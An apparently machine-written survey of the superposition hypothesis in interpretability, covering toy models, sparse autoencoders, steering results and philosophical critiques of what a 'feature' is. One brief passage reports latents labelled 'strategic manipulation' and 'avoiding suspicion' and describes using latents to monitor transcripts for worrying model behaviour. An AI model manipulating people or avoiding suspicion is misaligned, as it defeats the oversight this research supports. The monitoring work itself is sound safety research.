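# Critiques of and Alternatives to the Superposition Hypothesis

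## What the superposition hypothesis says

The superposition hypothesis is the claim that an artificial neural network represents more features (variables it tracks, such as whether a text is in French) than it has dimensions. The features therefore share dimensions, which causes errors, but these stay small as long as few features are active at once. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts. Several researchers had speculated along these lines before *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) first stated the hypothesis in full and demonstrated the effect in very small networks.

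### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network processes its input layer by layer. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per number. In a language model, every token (a word or a piece of a word) has its own activation at every layer. When the numbers are the outputs of individual neurons, the obvious way to interpret them is to find out what makes each neuron fire.

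Some neurons can be interpreted individually, but many others respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A monosemantic unit has a single meaning that a person can state.

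Researchers can also look for meaning in directions in a vector space. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". One direction seems to represent gender and another royalty. A direction usually involves many neurons. A neuron that cleanly detects one thing is the special case in which the direction lies along its axis.

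Elhage and colleagues put this into an equation. If a layer has m dimensions and the network represents n features there, then

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here h is the activation. Each f is the strength of one feature on the current input, and is zero when the feature is absent. Each w is a feature direction, a vector of m numbers that stays the same across inputs. Superposition means that n exceeds m. The equation does not limit how complicated a feature may be. A network may need many nonlinear steps to decide whether a sentence is sarcastic, but the equation describes only how the layer represents the answer.

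The word "linear" has caused some confusion. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that the 2022 definition had mixed up the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly. Olah's revised definition no longer requires features to be one-dimensional, but it keeps linearity, which means that features combine by addition and that a feature grows more intense as its vector grows longer. A feature that needs several dimensions, such as a circle representing the days of the week, can meet both conditions. The revision reconciles the hypothesis with some apparent counterexamples but makes it less definite.

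### How the features fit

A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more features than dimensions, some feature directions must overlap. Two mathematical results suggest that this overlap can be manageable. The first is that the number of directions that can be almost perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the dimension. The second, from the field of compressed sensing, is that a long vector whose entries are mostly zero can often be reconstructed from a short summary.

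To read the strength of feature i from an activation, the simplest method is to take the dot product with that feature's own direction. If all directions have length 1, the result is

wᵢ · h = fᵢ + (the sum, over every other feature j, of fⱼ × (wᵢ · wⱼ))

The part after the plus sign is interference: error that comes from other active features whose directions overlap with this one.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, illustrates the effect with three features in a plane. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), so each pair has a dot product of −0.5. Suppose also that strengths are never negative, and that after taking the dot products the network applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

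| Active features (strength 1) | Activation | Dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers its value exactly, even though three features share two dimensions. When two are active, it identifies the right pair but gives each at half its strength. A better decoder could recover the full values if at least one feature is guaranteed to be absent. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can distinguish the two.

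The benefit of packing in extra features therefore depends on how often features coincide, which depends on how sparse they are. If each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000. If each is active on half of all inputs, two or more coincide half the time. Training that minimises average error favours packing in extra features much more strongly when features are sparse than when they are dense.

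The same reasoning extends to large layers. Suppose at most k features are active at once, each with a strength of at most 1, and every overlap is smaller than ε/k. Then the interference on any reading is less than k × ε/k = ε. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that random directions can meet this condition for a number of features exponential in the width of the layer. If the network reads all its features with one linear map, the necessary width grows roughly with the square of k, whereas a width roughly proportional to k is enough for a nonlinear decoder.

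They also showed that feature directions do not strictly have to be nearly perpendicular, although they are usually pictured that way. A network may read a feature along a different vector from the one it writes along, and only the overlap between one feature's reading vector and the other features' writing vectors has to be small.

Counting directions is not enough to establish superposition, because any number of distinct directions can be drawn in a plane. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto et al., 2026) therefore uses a definition that requires each feature direction to overlap with at least one other in the set, and a single decoder to recover every feature to within a fixed tolerance. Shi and colleagues adopt this definition and separately measure the number of recoverable features per dimension, which is above one when there are more recoverable features than dimensions.

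### Six claims that travel together

Discussions of superposition often combine it with other claims about features. Smith (2024) separated several of these claims in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The list below gives those claims, plus sparsity.

1. Some features are linear directions. This is the weak linear representation hypothesis.
2. All features, or nearly all, are linear directions. This is the strong linear representation hypothesis.
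3. There are more features than dimensions.
4. Features are sparse: only a few of them are active on any one input.
5. Each feature is monosemantic.
6. A long enough list of features describes the model completely.

Strictly, the superposition hypothesis is that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. It depends on the weak linear hypothesis, because the things that overlap are directions, but it does not depend on the strong one. For example, a layer of 1,000 dimensions might represent 5,000 features as directions and a few dozen more nonlinearly. Superposition would then be true of the 5,000, but the strong linear hypothesis would be false.

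*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) includes sparsity in the hypothesis itself, as the condition under which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Sparsity is better treated as the explanation of why this scheme works. A network could have more features than dimensions without sparsity, but someone would then have to explain how it reads them back.

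Monosemanticity is a separate assumption from the strong linear hypothesis. A network might use a direction to represent something like a program's loop counter, which has a clear role in the computation but no obvious meaning to a person who looks only at inputs and outputs. The claim of completeness fails if either assumption does.

The evidence for these claims is very uneven. Sharkey and colleagues support the weak linear hypothesis by citing the success of linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property off the activations), steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations), and sparse autoencoders, which find interpretable directions. They also cite counterexamples to the strong hypothesis in some models. But even excellent evidence for the weak hypothesis would not settle whether a layer has more features than dimensions. As Shi and colleagues point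 out, a layer could have fewer features than dimensions, all of them perpendicular, and still represent them linearly. Probes and steering would work on such a layer too.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition was meant to explain polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. Suppose there are two features and two neurons, and each feature's direction lies along its own neuron's axis, so that each neuron responds to one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, the first feature raises both neurons' activations, while the second raises one and lowers the other. Each neuron now responds to two unrelated features. This is not superposition, because there are still only two features in two dimensions, and their directions are still perpendicular, so neither interferes with the other.

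Such a rotation is more likely in some parts of a network than in others. A transformer's residual stream, the running sum that its layers read from and write to, has no special axes, so features would line up with its individual dimensions only by luck. In layers that apply a function such as the ReLU to each neuron separately, training somewhat favors features that align with neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) searched such layers for interpretable neurons for this reason. A polysemantic neuron there is stronger evidence of superposition, because a rotation is a less natural explanation.

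Polysemantic neurons are not conclusive evidence of superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single neuron that either fires or doesn't, and four equally common features, A to D, exactly one of which is present at a time. Each feature calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but otherwise has to split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for either A or B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because this loss is lower, training favors the neuron that responds to two features.

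Superposition does imply polysemanticity, since a layer with more feature directions than neurons must have at least one neuron that responds to several features. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a real trained model comes from superposition and how much comes from rotation or from effects like the one above.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the hypothesis is right, reading a network means recovering its feature directions, and older tools cannot do it. Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the main axes of a cloud of data, returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions. Researchers therefore turned to sparse dictionary learning, which looks for a larger set of directions and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained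 on the activations of the model under study. It has two steps:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder turns the activation h into a long list z, which may have many times more entries than h. The decoder then rebuilds an approximation ĥ by adding up the columns of D, each multiplied by its entry in z. The matrices U and D and the offsets b and c are all learned. In the basic version, training minimises

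‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The squared term is the reconstruction error, and the other term is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. Without the penalty, an SAE with twice as many entries as the activation has dimensions could reach zero error by copying the positive and negative parts of each coordinate, which would reveal nothing. The penalty pushes the SAE towards explanations that use few entries at a time. The columns of D have a fixed length because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging D.

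Apart from the constant offset, the decoder has the same form as the core equation of superposition, with the columns of D as the feature directions and z as the strengths. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. They kept the encoder simple because a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model's own simple layers could not.

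This report calls a dictionary entry a latent because it is an open question whether the entry matches a feature of the network. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary in advance, so it doesn't show how many features the network has. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only about 12 million were ever active. SAEs are also built on the assumption that features are sparse, linear and one-dimensional, and they produce a dictionary whether or not that assumption is true.

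Critics dispute the hypothesis at several of these points. Some object that "feature" has no settled definition, which makes a count of features ill-defined too. Others propose different formats. In a factored code, colour and shape would each have their own subspace, and the network would combine the two. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) questions whether a mere "bag of features" can capture structure such as which property belongs to which object, and relational accounts start from this doubt. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) argues that some features are multi-dimensional, and on the manifold view the natural unit is a curve or surface.

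The remaining disputes are about evidence: whether the toy models' assumptions already contain their conclusion, whether the geometry and low dimension of real activations fit the hypothesis, and whether dictionary learning finds anything in trained networks that it would not find in random ones. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) adds that SAE results reflect the SAE's assumptions as well as the network itself. The question of whether any observation could refute the hypothesis underlies all of these disputes.

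## The case for sparse features in superposition

Defenders of the hypothesis start by pointing out that a language model has far more useful distinctions to make than a layer has dimensions. The model predicts text better if it can tell apart many things, such as people, towns, chemical elements, programming errors and tones of voice, but a layer has only thousands of dimensions, perhaps tens of thousands. Defenders then have to show that a layer could represent all these distinctions anyway, and that training would push it to do so.

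### The packing argument

Most properties are absent from most texts. In the data that Bricken and colleagues used for their one-layer model, only 0.13% of tokens were in Arabic script, and mentions of any particular person or street are much rarer. Nearly all features are therefore zero on any single token.

Sparsity matters because the interference in a feature's reading depends on how many other features are active, not on how many exist. Two random unit vectors in m dimensions typically have a dot product of about ±1/√m. If k other features are active at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel, and the total interference is typically about √(k/m). In a layer of 4,096 dimensions with 30 active features, that is about 0.09, whether the layer has five thousand features or a million.

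More features mean more chances of a false alarm. Suppose the network treats a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5. With 30 features active, a million absent features would produce a false alarm on fewer than one input in a hundred. With 100 active, the typical interference rises to 0.16, and the million absent features would produce about 700 false alarms per input. Packing therefore works very well up to a certain number of active features and then fails quickly. Training can improve on random directions by giving overlapping directions to features that rarely occur together. Bricken and colleagues suggest languages as an example, since a text is seldom in two at once.

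A smaller example shows why training would favour packing. A network has one dimension for two equally important features. It can use the dimension for one feature and ignore the other, or it can point the two in opposite directions and use a ReLU to read positive values as the first and negative values as the second. Each feature is independently active with probability p, at strength 1. Ignoring a feature gives an average squared error of p(1 − p), even if the network always outputs the feature's average. Sharing the dimension causes error only when both features are active, because they cancel and the network outputs zero for both. This gives an average squared error of 2p². Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one third, and at p = 1% its error is about fifty times smaller.

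The nonlinear step is essential. Shi and colleagues note that when these two features share one dimension, every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues found pairs of features in opposite directions in their trained toy networks, and this was the first kind of sharing to appear as they made the features sparser.

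The first step is probably the weakest. A network may not need millions of features to represent the world's millions of distinguishable things, because it might represent many of them by combining a few reusable parts. The packing argument shows that superposition helps if the useful features are numerous and sparse, but it cannot show that they are.

### A noisy copy of a larger network

Elhage and colleagues also suggest that real networks in superposition may be "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The much larger network would have one neuron for every feature. On any input, nearly all of its neurons would be inactive, and no feature would interfere with another. On this view, the trained network does roughly what the larger one would do, with fewer neurons and some error.

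This is a bolder claim than the packing argument, because the small network has to compute with its features as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues showed that a toy network could compute absolute values while its features were in superposition. But Shi and colleagues describe a result that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to be able to compute every task in the family than a layer needs to hold the answers. So even if a layer has room for exponentially many directions, the network that the small one imitates need not be exponentially large. Elhage and colleagues also said it was very unclear what to generalise from toy models to real networks.

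If the superposition hypothesis is right, a sparse autoencoder with more latents than the layer has neurons should recover something like the neurons of the larger network that the model is thought to simulate. Those latents should be easier to understand than the real neurons, and changing a latent should affect the model's output in a way that fits the latent's meaning.

### The one-layer study of 2023

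Bricken and colleagues tested these expectations mainly on a dictionary of 4,096 latents for their layer of 512 neurons. One author scored 162 latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The author saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many neurons look monosemantic if one sees only their strongest responses. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the author could not form even a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. In an automated version, the language model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit and then used it to judge which tokens the unit would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, against 50% for guessing.

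They also closely examined a few latents that were easy to analyse. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 81% of the tokens that activated it and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The neuron that tracked this latent best responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone inspecting neurons one at a time would have missed the Arabic latent. When the researchers trained a second model from a different random start, its dictionary contained a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic latent in the first model.

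To measure how much of the layer the dictionary captured, they replaced the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction. The dictionary with 4,096 latents preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. They also compared the results with a dictionary for a randomised model, a kind of control that researchers later argued about.

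Later work has challenged the comparison with neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, an early interpretability researcher now at the company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. The best-known example was a circuit in the vision model Inception v1 in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, now says that no later neuron uses that combination. When he retrained improved versions of the model at different sizes, neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated ones. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron responses have one main job. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026),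 also finds that neurons are sparse and can be described concisely.

If this holds up, a median score of 0 reflects one small model and the tools of 2023 more than neural networks in general. It would also affect the packing argument, since a network short of room would merge related things instead of overlapping unrelated ones. Superposition may still occur in a transformer's residual stream, though. The neurons all write into that stream and usually far outnumber its dimensions. If most of them have a meaning of their own, the stream may have to carry more features than it has dimensions.

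### Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model is a favourable case, because its features affect the output almost linearly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

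Some of the latents they found represented things much more abstract than Arabic script. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to the bridge in several languages and in images, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. Another responded to errors in code, such as misspelled variables, division by zero and invalid inputs. It fired on similar bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on a misspelling in ordinary English. For 82% of a random sample of latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

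Larger dictionaries also had latents for rarer concepts. Among chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept had about an even chance of having its own latent once its frequency in the data reached roughly one over the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) builds a similar pattern into a general theory.

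The number of latents in the largest dictionary gives defenders their best argument from dictionaries to superposition. If only one in a hundred of its 12 million live latents matched a separate feature, the layer would represent 120,000 features, almost certainly more than it has dimensions. The argument depends on those features being separate. Templeton and colleagues found that a single "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary split into eleven narrower ones in the largest. A critic can reply that the extra latents divide a smaller set of features more finely, in which case their number is little evidence of how many features the layer represents.

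### Steering

An SAE learns from activations without information about how the model uses them, so a latent could reflect a pattern in the training text that the model ignores. Researchers test for this by steering, which means holding a latent at a chosen value while the model runs and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the latent's interpretation predicts.

Setting a latent to a chosen value in Claude 3 Sonnet often changed the model's output in a way that matched the latent's interpretation. With the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. With the code-error latent at three times its maximum, it invented an error message for correct code. With the same latent at a large negative value, it predicted the output that a program would have given without its bug. When a latent for addition was forced on while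 the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. Templeton and colleagues also built steering directions by subtracting the activations for a few contrasting examples, and most of these failed where the latents had worked. They caution that the comparison applies only when very few examples are available.

These results are good evidence that the directions affect the model's behavior. They are weaker evidence about how the model normally uses them, since the model never reaches ten times the usual maximum on its own. Like any steering result, they also do not show how many features the model has.

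Anthropic later found that a latent's apparent meaning can be a poor guide to its effect. Its *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 describes two latents from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the computation of layers. Both seemed to stand for "green", and both were active when the model was asked the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red". Suppressing the other left that answer unchanged but altered the answer to a question about the hexadecimal code for green. The researchers then took ten groups of such lookalikes and had a language model pick out the latent in each that would steer output. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when shown the texts that most activated each latent, and 0.355 when also shown which tokens and later latents each one promoted. The researchers had chosen groups that were hard to tell apart,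 so these scores do not show that most labels are wrong.

### What defenders concede

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The model could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full set of features, and that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take more computing power than training the model had.

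A dictionary that lacks a latent for a concept has not necessarily missed a feature. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. The boroughs without latents could be features too rare for the dictionary to learn, as defenders tend to suppose, or combinations of other features with no direction of their own.

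There is also no ground truth to check an SAE's features against, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that the SAE's training objective is only a proxy for what they want. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, although they thought the matches between separately trained models favoured the first view. Templeton and colleagues called superposition a useful theory that "still isn't that tested", and considered higher-dimensional feature manifolds quite plausible.

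Together, the two studies strongly support the weak linear representation hypothesis by showing that many interpretable properties have directions and that the model uses at least some of them. They cannot strongly support the strong version, because an SAE returns only directions. Anything the network encodes another way will end up in the reconstruction error or spread across several latents, and finding more successful latents would not reveal it.

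### How laboratories use dictionaries now

Anthropic still uses SAEs, mostly to investigate particular behaviours. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) lists SAE latents among several "practical tools for investigating model behavior". *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports that researchers trained an SAE on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model. The SAE's latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

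The *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 describe a routine in which researchers find a transcript where the model behaves worryingly, identify important latents that were active, and use them to monitor other transcripts or trace how the behaviour arose. Anthropic calls SAEs "a valuable tool" for this, but also says that many latents are "boring" and that a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of activations to interpret. One remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE. A language model judge preferred the resulting latents 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn, though they were worse at picking out one turn from ten (74% against 95%).

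Activations can also be interpreted without dictionaries. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another to rebuild the activation from the description. This method does not require assuming that activations are sums of sparse directions. Anthropic used it in its audit of Opus 4.6 as well.

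The ambition of decomposing a whole model into its features has lost priority. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the Anthropic team's priorities have "shifted substantially" over the past year, from full decomposition towards work that can help safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehaviour and the worry that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. These reasons for wanting results sooner would apply whether or not the superposition hypothesis is true.

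## The objection that "feature" has no settled meaning

According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. The dimensions are easy to count, but counting the features requires a definition of "feature". "Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al., 2022) considers three definitions and finds problems with all of them.

### Three definitions from 2022

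The broadest rule counts any function of the input as a feature. Elhage and colleagues thought this too permissive, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures of features. It would also make superposition trivial. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and its activation is (a, b), where a is how strongly a picture shows a cat and b how strongly it shows a car. Then a + b and a − b are functions of the input too, and

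(a, b) = ½a(1, 0) + ½b(0, 1) + ¼(a + b)(1, 1) + ¼(a − b)(1, −1)

The layer now has four features in two dimensions. Some of their directions overlap, and a decoder can recover all four exactly. Almost any layer would be in superposition by this standard.

Linearity would become trivial as well. In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues describe a way to store two numbers between 0 and 1 as a single number. It amounts to keeping the first decimal digit of one and writing the digits of the other after it, so 0.37 and 0.52 become 0.352. No linear readout can recover the second number accurately. But 0.352 is also a function of the input, so one could call it the feature and say that the layer represents it linearly. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

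A narrower rule counts only properties that people can understand. This fits the examples that inspired the term, but Elhage and colleagues did not want to exclude features that nobody understands yet. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed. Under this rule, the structure would become a feature only once someone understood it, even if the network had not changed. The rule also nearly makes features monosemantic by definition, although their monosemanticity is supposed to be a discovery about networks.

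Elhage and colleagues had another definition in mind when they wrote their paper, in which a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear in many vision models. This definition allows for features that people do not understand, and it presumably excludes "cat plus car". Elhage and colleagues call it "slightly circular". The hypothesis says that a trained network imitates a larger one with a neuron for every feature, and the definition then uses a larger network to define a feature. Lewis Smith objects in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* that the definition makes sense only if the world already divides into such properties and large networks give each one a place of its own, both of which are disputed.

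The definition is also hard to apply. Elhage and colleagues expect even very large networks to keep many features in superposition. If features differ in importance, any given feature should get its own neuron in a large enough network, but nobody knows how large that is. A researcher who cannot find the neuron can always suppose that a larger network would have it. Elhage and colleagues concede that the definition does not help with features observed only in superposition, which matter most here.

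Network size may also change what neurons represent. In Cammarata's retrained vision models, the smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts. If "car" has a neuron in one network and "sports car" has one in a larger network, both are features by this definition, which leaves open whether the smaller network represents one or both.

### Inside the network or out in the world

In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams points out a further ambiguity. Researchers sometimes use "feature" to mean something inside a network, as when they write that weights connect features, and sometimes to mean a property of the input, such as a dog's snout. Philosophers call the internal thing the vehicle of a representation and what it stands for the content. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

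A network can represent more things (contents) than it has internal structures for representing them (vehicles). Three directions for colours and three for shapes can together represent nine coloured shapes. Ten neurons that are each on or off can distinguish 1,024 inputs without superposition. The superposition hypothesis has to be about vehicles, because only directions can overlap. But the packing argument begins with the number of things a model can usefully tell apart, which is a number of contents. Someone who uses "feature" for both can easily substitute one number for the other without noticing.

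Representations also have different kinds of content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take up the philosopher David Chalmers's point that a representation might stand for an object, a property, a relation or an entire proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Researchers don't yet know how models build representations of propositions out of smaller ones, so it is unclear whether a represented proposition should count as one feature or as an arrangement of several.

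### Smith's case against the strong feature hypothesis

Smith worked on Google DeepMind's interpretability team when he published his essay in August 2024, though he wrote in his own name. He accepts the weak linear representation hypothesis and treats superposition as relatively uncomplicated. He criticizes the combination of the strong linear hypothesis and monosemanticity, which the claim of completeness depends on.

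Smith doubts that the world comes divided into simple concepts. He asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds. If "greyhound" is a concept too, he asks whether it is simpler than "dog", and whether a network should give it a separate feature or treat it as a variation. Using a bigger dictionary does not settle these questions. Smith cites an observation by Leo Gao, a co-author of an OpenAI paper on SAEs, that a wide enough SAE could learn one latent for every data point. Smith compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges story about a man with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name and cannot see that this is the opposite of a number system.

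This is a good argument against the claim that a list of features is complete, since the list can keep growing without explaining more. It is not evidence against linear encoding, because a network could have directions for both "dog" and "greyhound". Defenders can reply that they need to know which distinctions a particular network makes, whether or not the concepts are simple in themselves.

Smith also argues against monosemanticity with the example of a loop counter, a variable that would keep track of repeated steps while the model processes a single token. He distinguishes this from the features researchers have found for "the nth item in a list", which count over many tokens of text and so still describe the input. He would be surprised if models had no variables like loop counters, unless they can perform only shallow computations. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* raises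 the related possibility that a network might use arbitrary "ID" vectors, with no meaning of their own, to mark which pieces of information belong together. These examples also count against judging latents by the texts that activate them, but not against linear encoding.

Smith also argues, following Wittgenstein, that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, which may vary from place to place. He had used SAEs to study how small language models handle relative clauses, as in "the dogs that the man sees are", where the verb must agree with "dogs". Several latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But across the whole dataset, many of them responded most strongly to something more specific. A label based on those responses would have missed what the latents were doing in the relative-clause sentences.

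Anthropic's two "green" latents are the reverse case, since they looked alike but had different effects. Both cases make global labels unreliable. If a latent's meaning shifts with context, that also casts doubt on decomposability, Elhage and colleagues' term for the property that each feature's meaning is independent of the values of the others. They consider decomposability the most important property on their list and treat it separately from linearity, so a network could encode everything along directions and still not be decomposable.

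### Knowledge without a feature

Smith's most far-reaching argument borrows a distinction from Daniel Dennett's essay "Styles of Mental Representation". *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) explains that an explicit representation is one that a system physically stores and uses. An implicit representation follows logically from explicit ones. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. Tacit representation is know-how built into the system. A pocket calculator outputs 4 for 2 + 2 without using any stored rule of arithmetic, because engineers designed its circuits to behave as the rules require. A calculator that looked up the answer in a table would represent it explicitly.

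A feature direction is an explicit representation, and Smith argues that a network need not have one for everything it has learned. Suppose a chess player chooses moves by picturing the board. The player then has to choose a move on the pictured board, which is much the same problem. At some point, some process must produce a move without consulting another representation. A network could likewise move knights correctly through a collection of circuits and rules of thumb, with no direction for the rule for how knights move.

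Smith's other chess example is AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It might choose a move because a search 200 moves deep led to better positions. Some variable presumably records the choice, but the reason may exist only in the search as a whole. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model. He uses the example to show that tacit knowledge is possible, but he gives no measured case from a language model.

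This argument comes closer than Smith's others to refuting the strong linear hypothesis, but its success depends on how "feature" is defined. If the rule about knights counts as a feature even when the network knows it only tacitly, not all features are directions and the strong hypothesis is false. If only explicit representations count, the strong hypothesis may still be true, but completeness fails because a full list of features would omit the rule. Spitzer argues that tacit representations are genuine representations because they carry information and have the function of carrying it. She also notes that Dennett described them less fully than the other two kinds.

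Claude 3 Sonnet could list London boroughs for which Templeton and colleagues found no latent. Smith says that such gaps show that features are missing from the dictionary only if a model must have a direction for everything it can recall. Without that assumption, one reason to expect enormous numbers of features is weaker, but superposition could still be true.

### The regress and Smith's later verdict

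In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He emphasized a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, how does the feature understand the concept? Philosophers call this the homunculus fallacy, after the idea that a person sees because a little man in their head watches the images. Smith thinks the regress was probably always fatal to versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity.

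That verdict seems too strong. The regress shows that activating a "dog" feature is not all there is to understanding dogs. But a direction can have a single stable meaning without any understanding, just as the height of the liquid in a thermometer stands for the temperature. The meaning can come from how the rest of the network uses the direction, and Smith himself holds that functions give representations their meaning.

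The regress does show that naming a feature explains little. In the original essay, Smith asked how much it explains to say that a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature". The feature might detect only Arabic letters, or it might also be sensitive to grammar, which would be much harder to explain.

The review also distinguishes a more modest view, that directions are a model's main internal format, whatever they mean. Smith finds this more defensible but remains sceptical. He adds that the strong view has become much less influential, and that people still find SAEs useful for exploring and debugging models rather than for finding a model's true variables.

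### Defining a feature by what it does

SAEs look for features in the statistics of activations. One could instead define a feature by its part in the network's computation, and recent philosophical work on representation suggests how. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that an internal state R of a system represents z if four conditions hold:

1. R carries information about z. In symbols, H(R) − H(R|z) > 0, where H(R) is the uncertainty about R and H(R|z) is the uncertainty that remains once z is known.
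2. The system can exploit this information.
3. Exploiting it enables behaviour related to z that is robust, meaning that small changes in circumstances do not disrupt it.
4. R plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink the printer had available. A person who navigates by the map uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. Without some requirement that the information be used, almost everything would represent almost everything it correlates with. Yetman cites the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that researchers call nearly any causal step between a network's input and output a representation. Yetman offers the four conditions as sufficient but perhaps not necessary, and doubts that a complete definition is possible.

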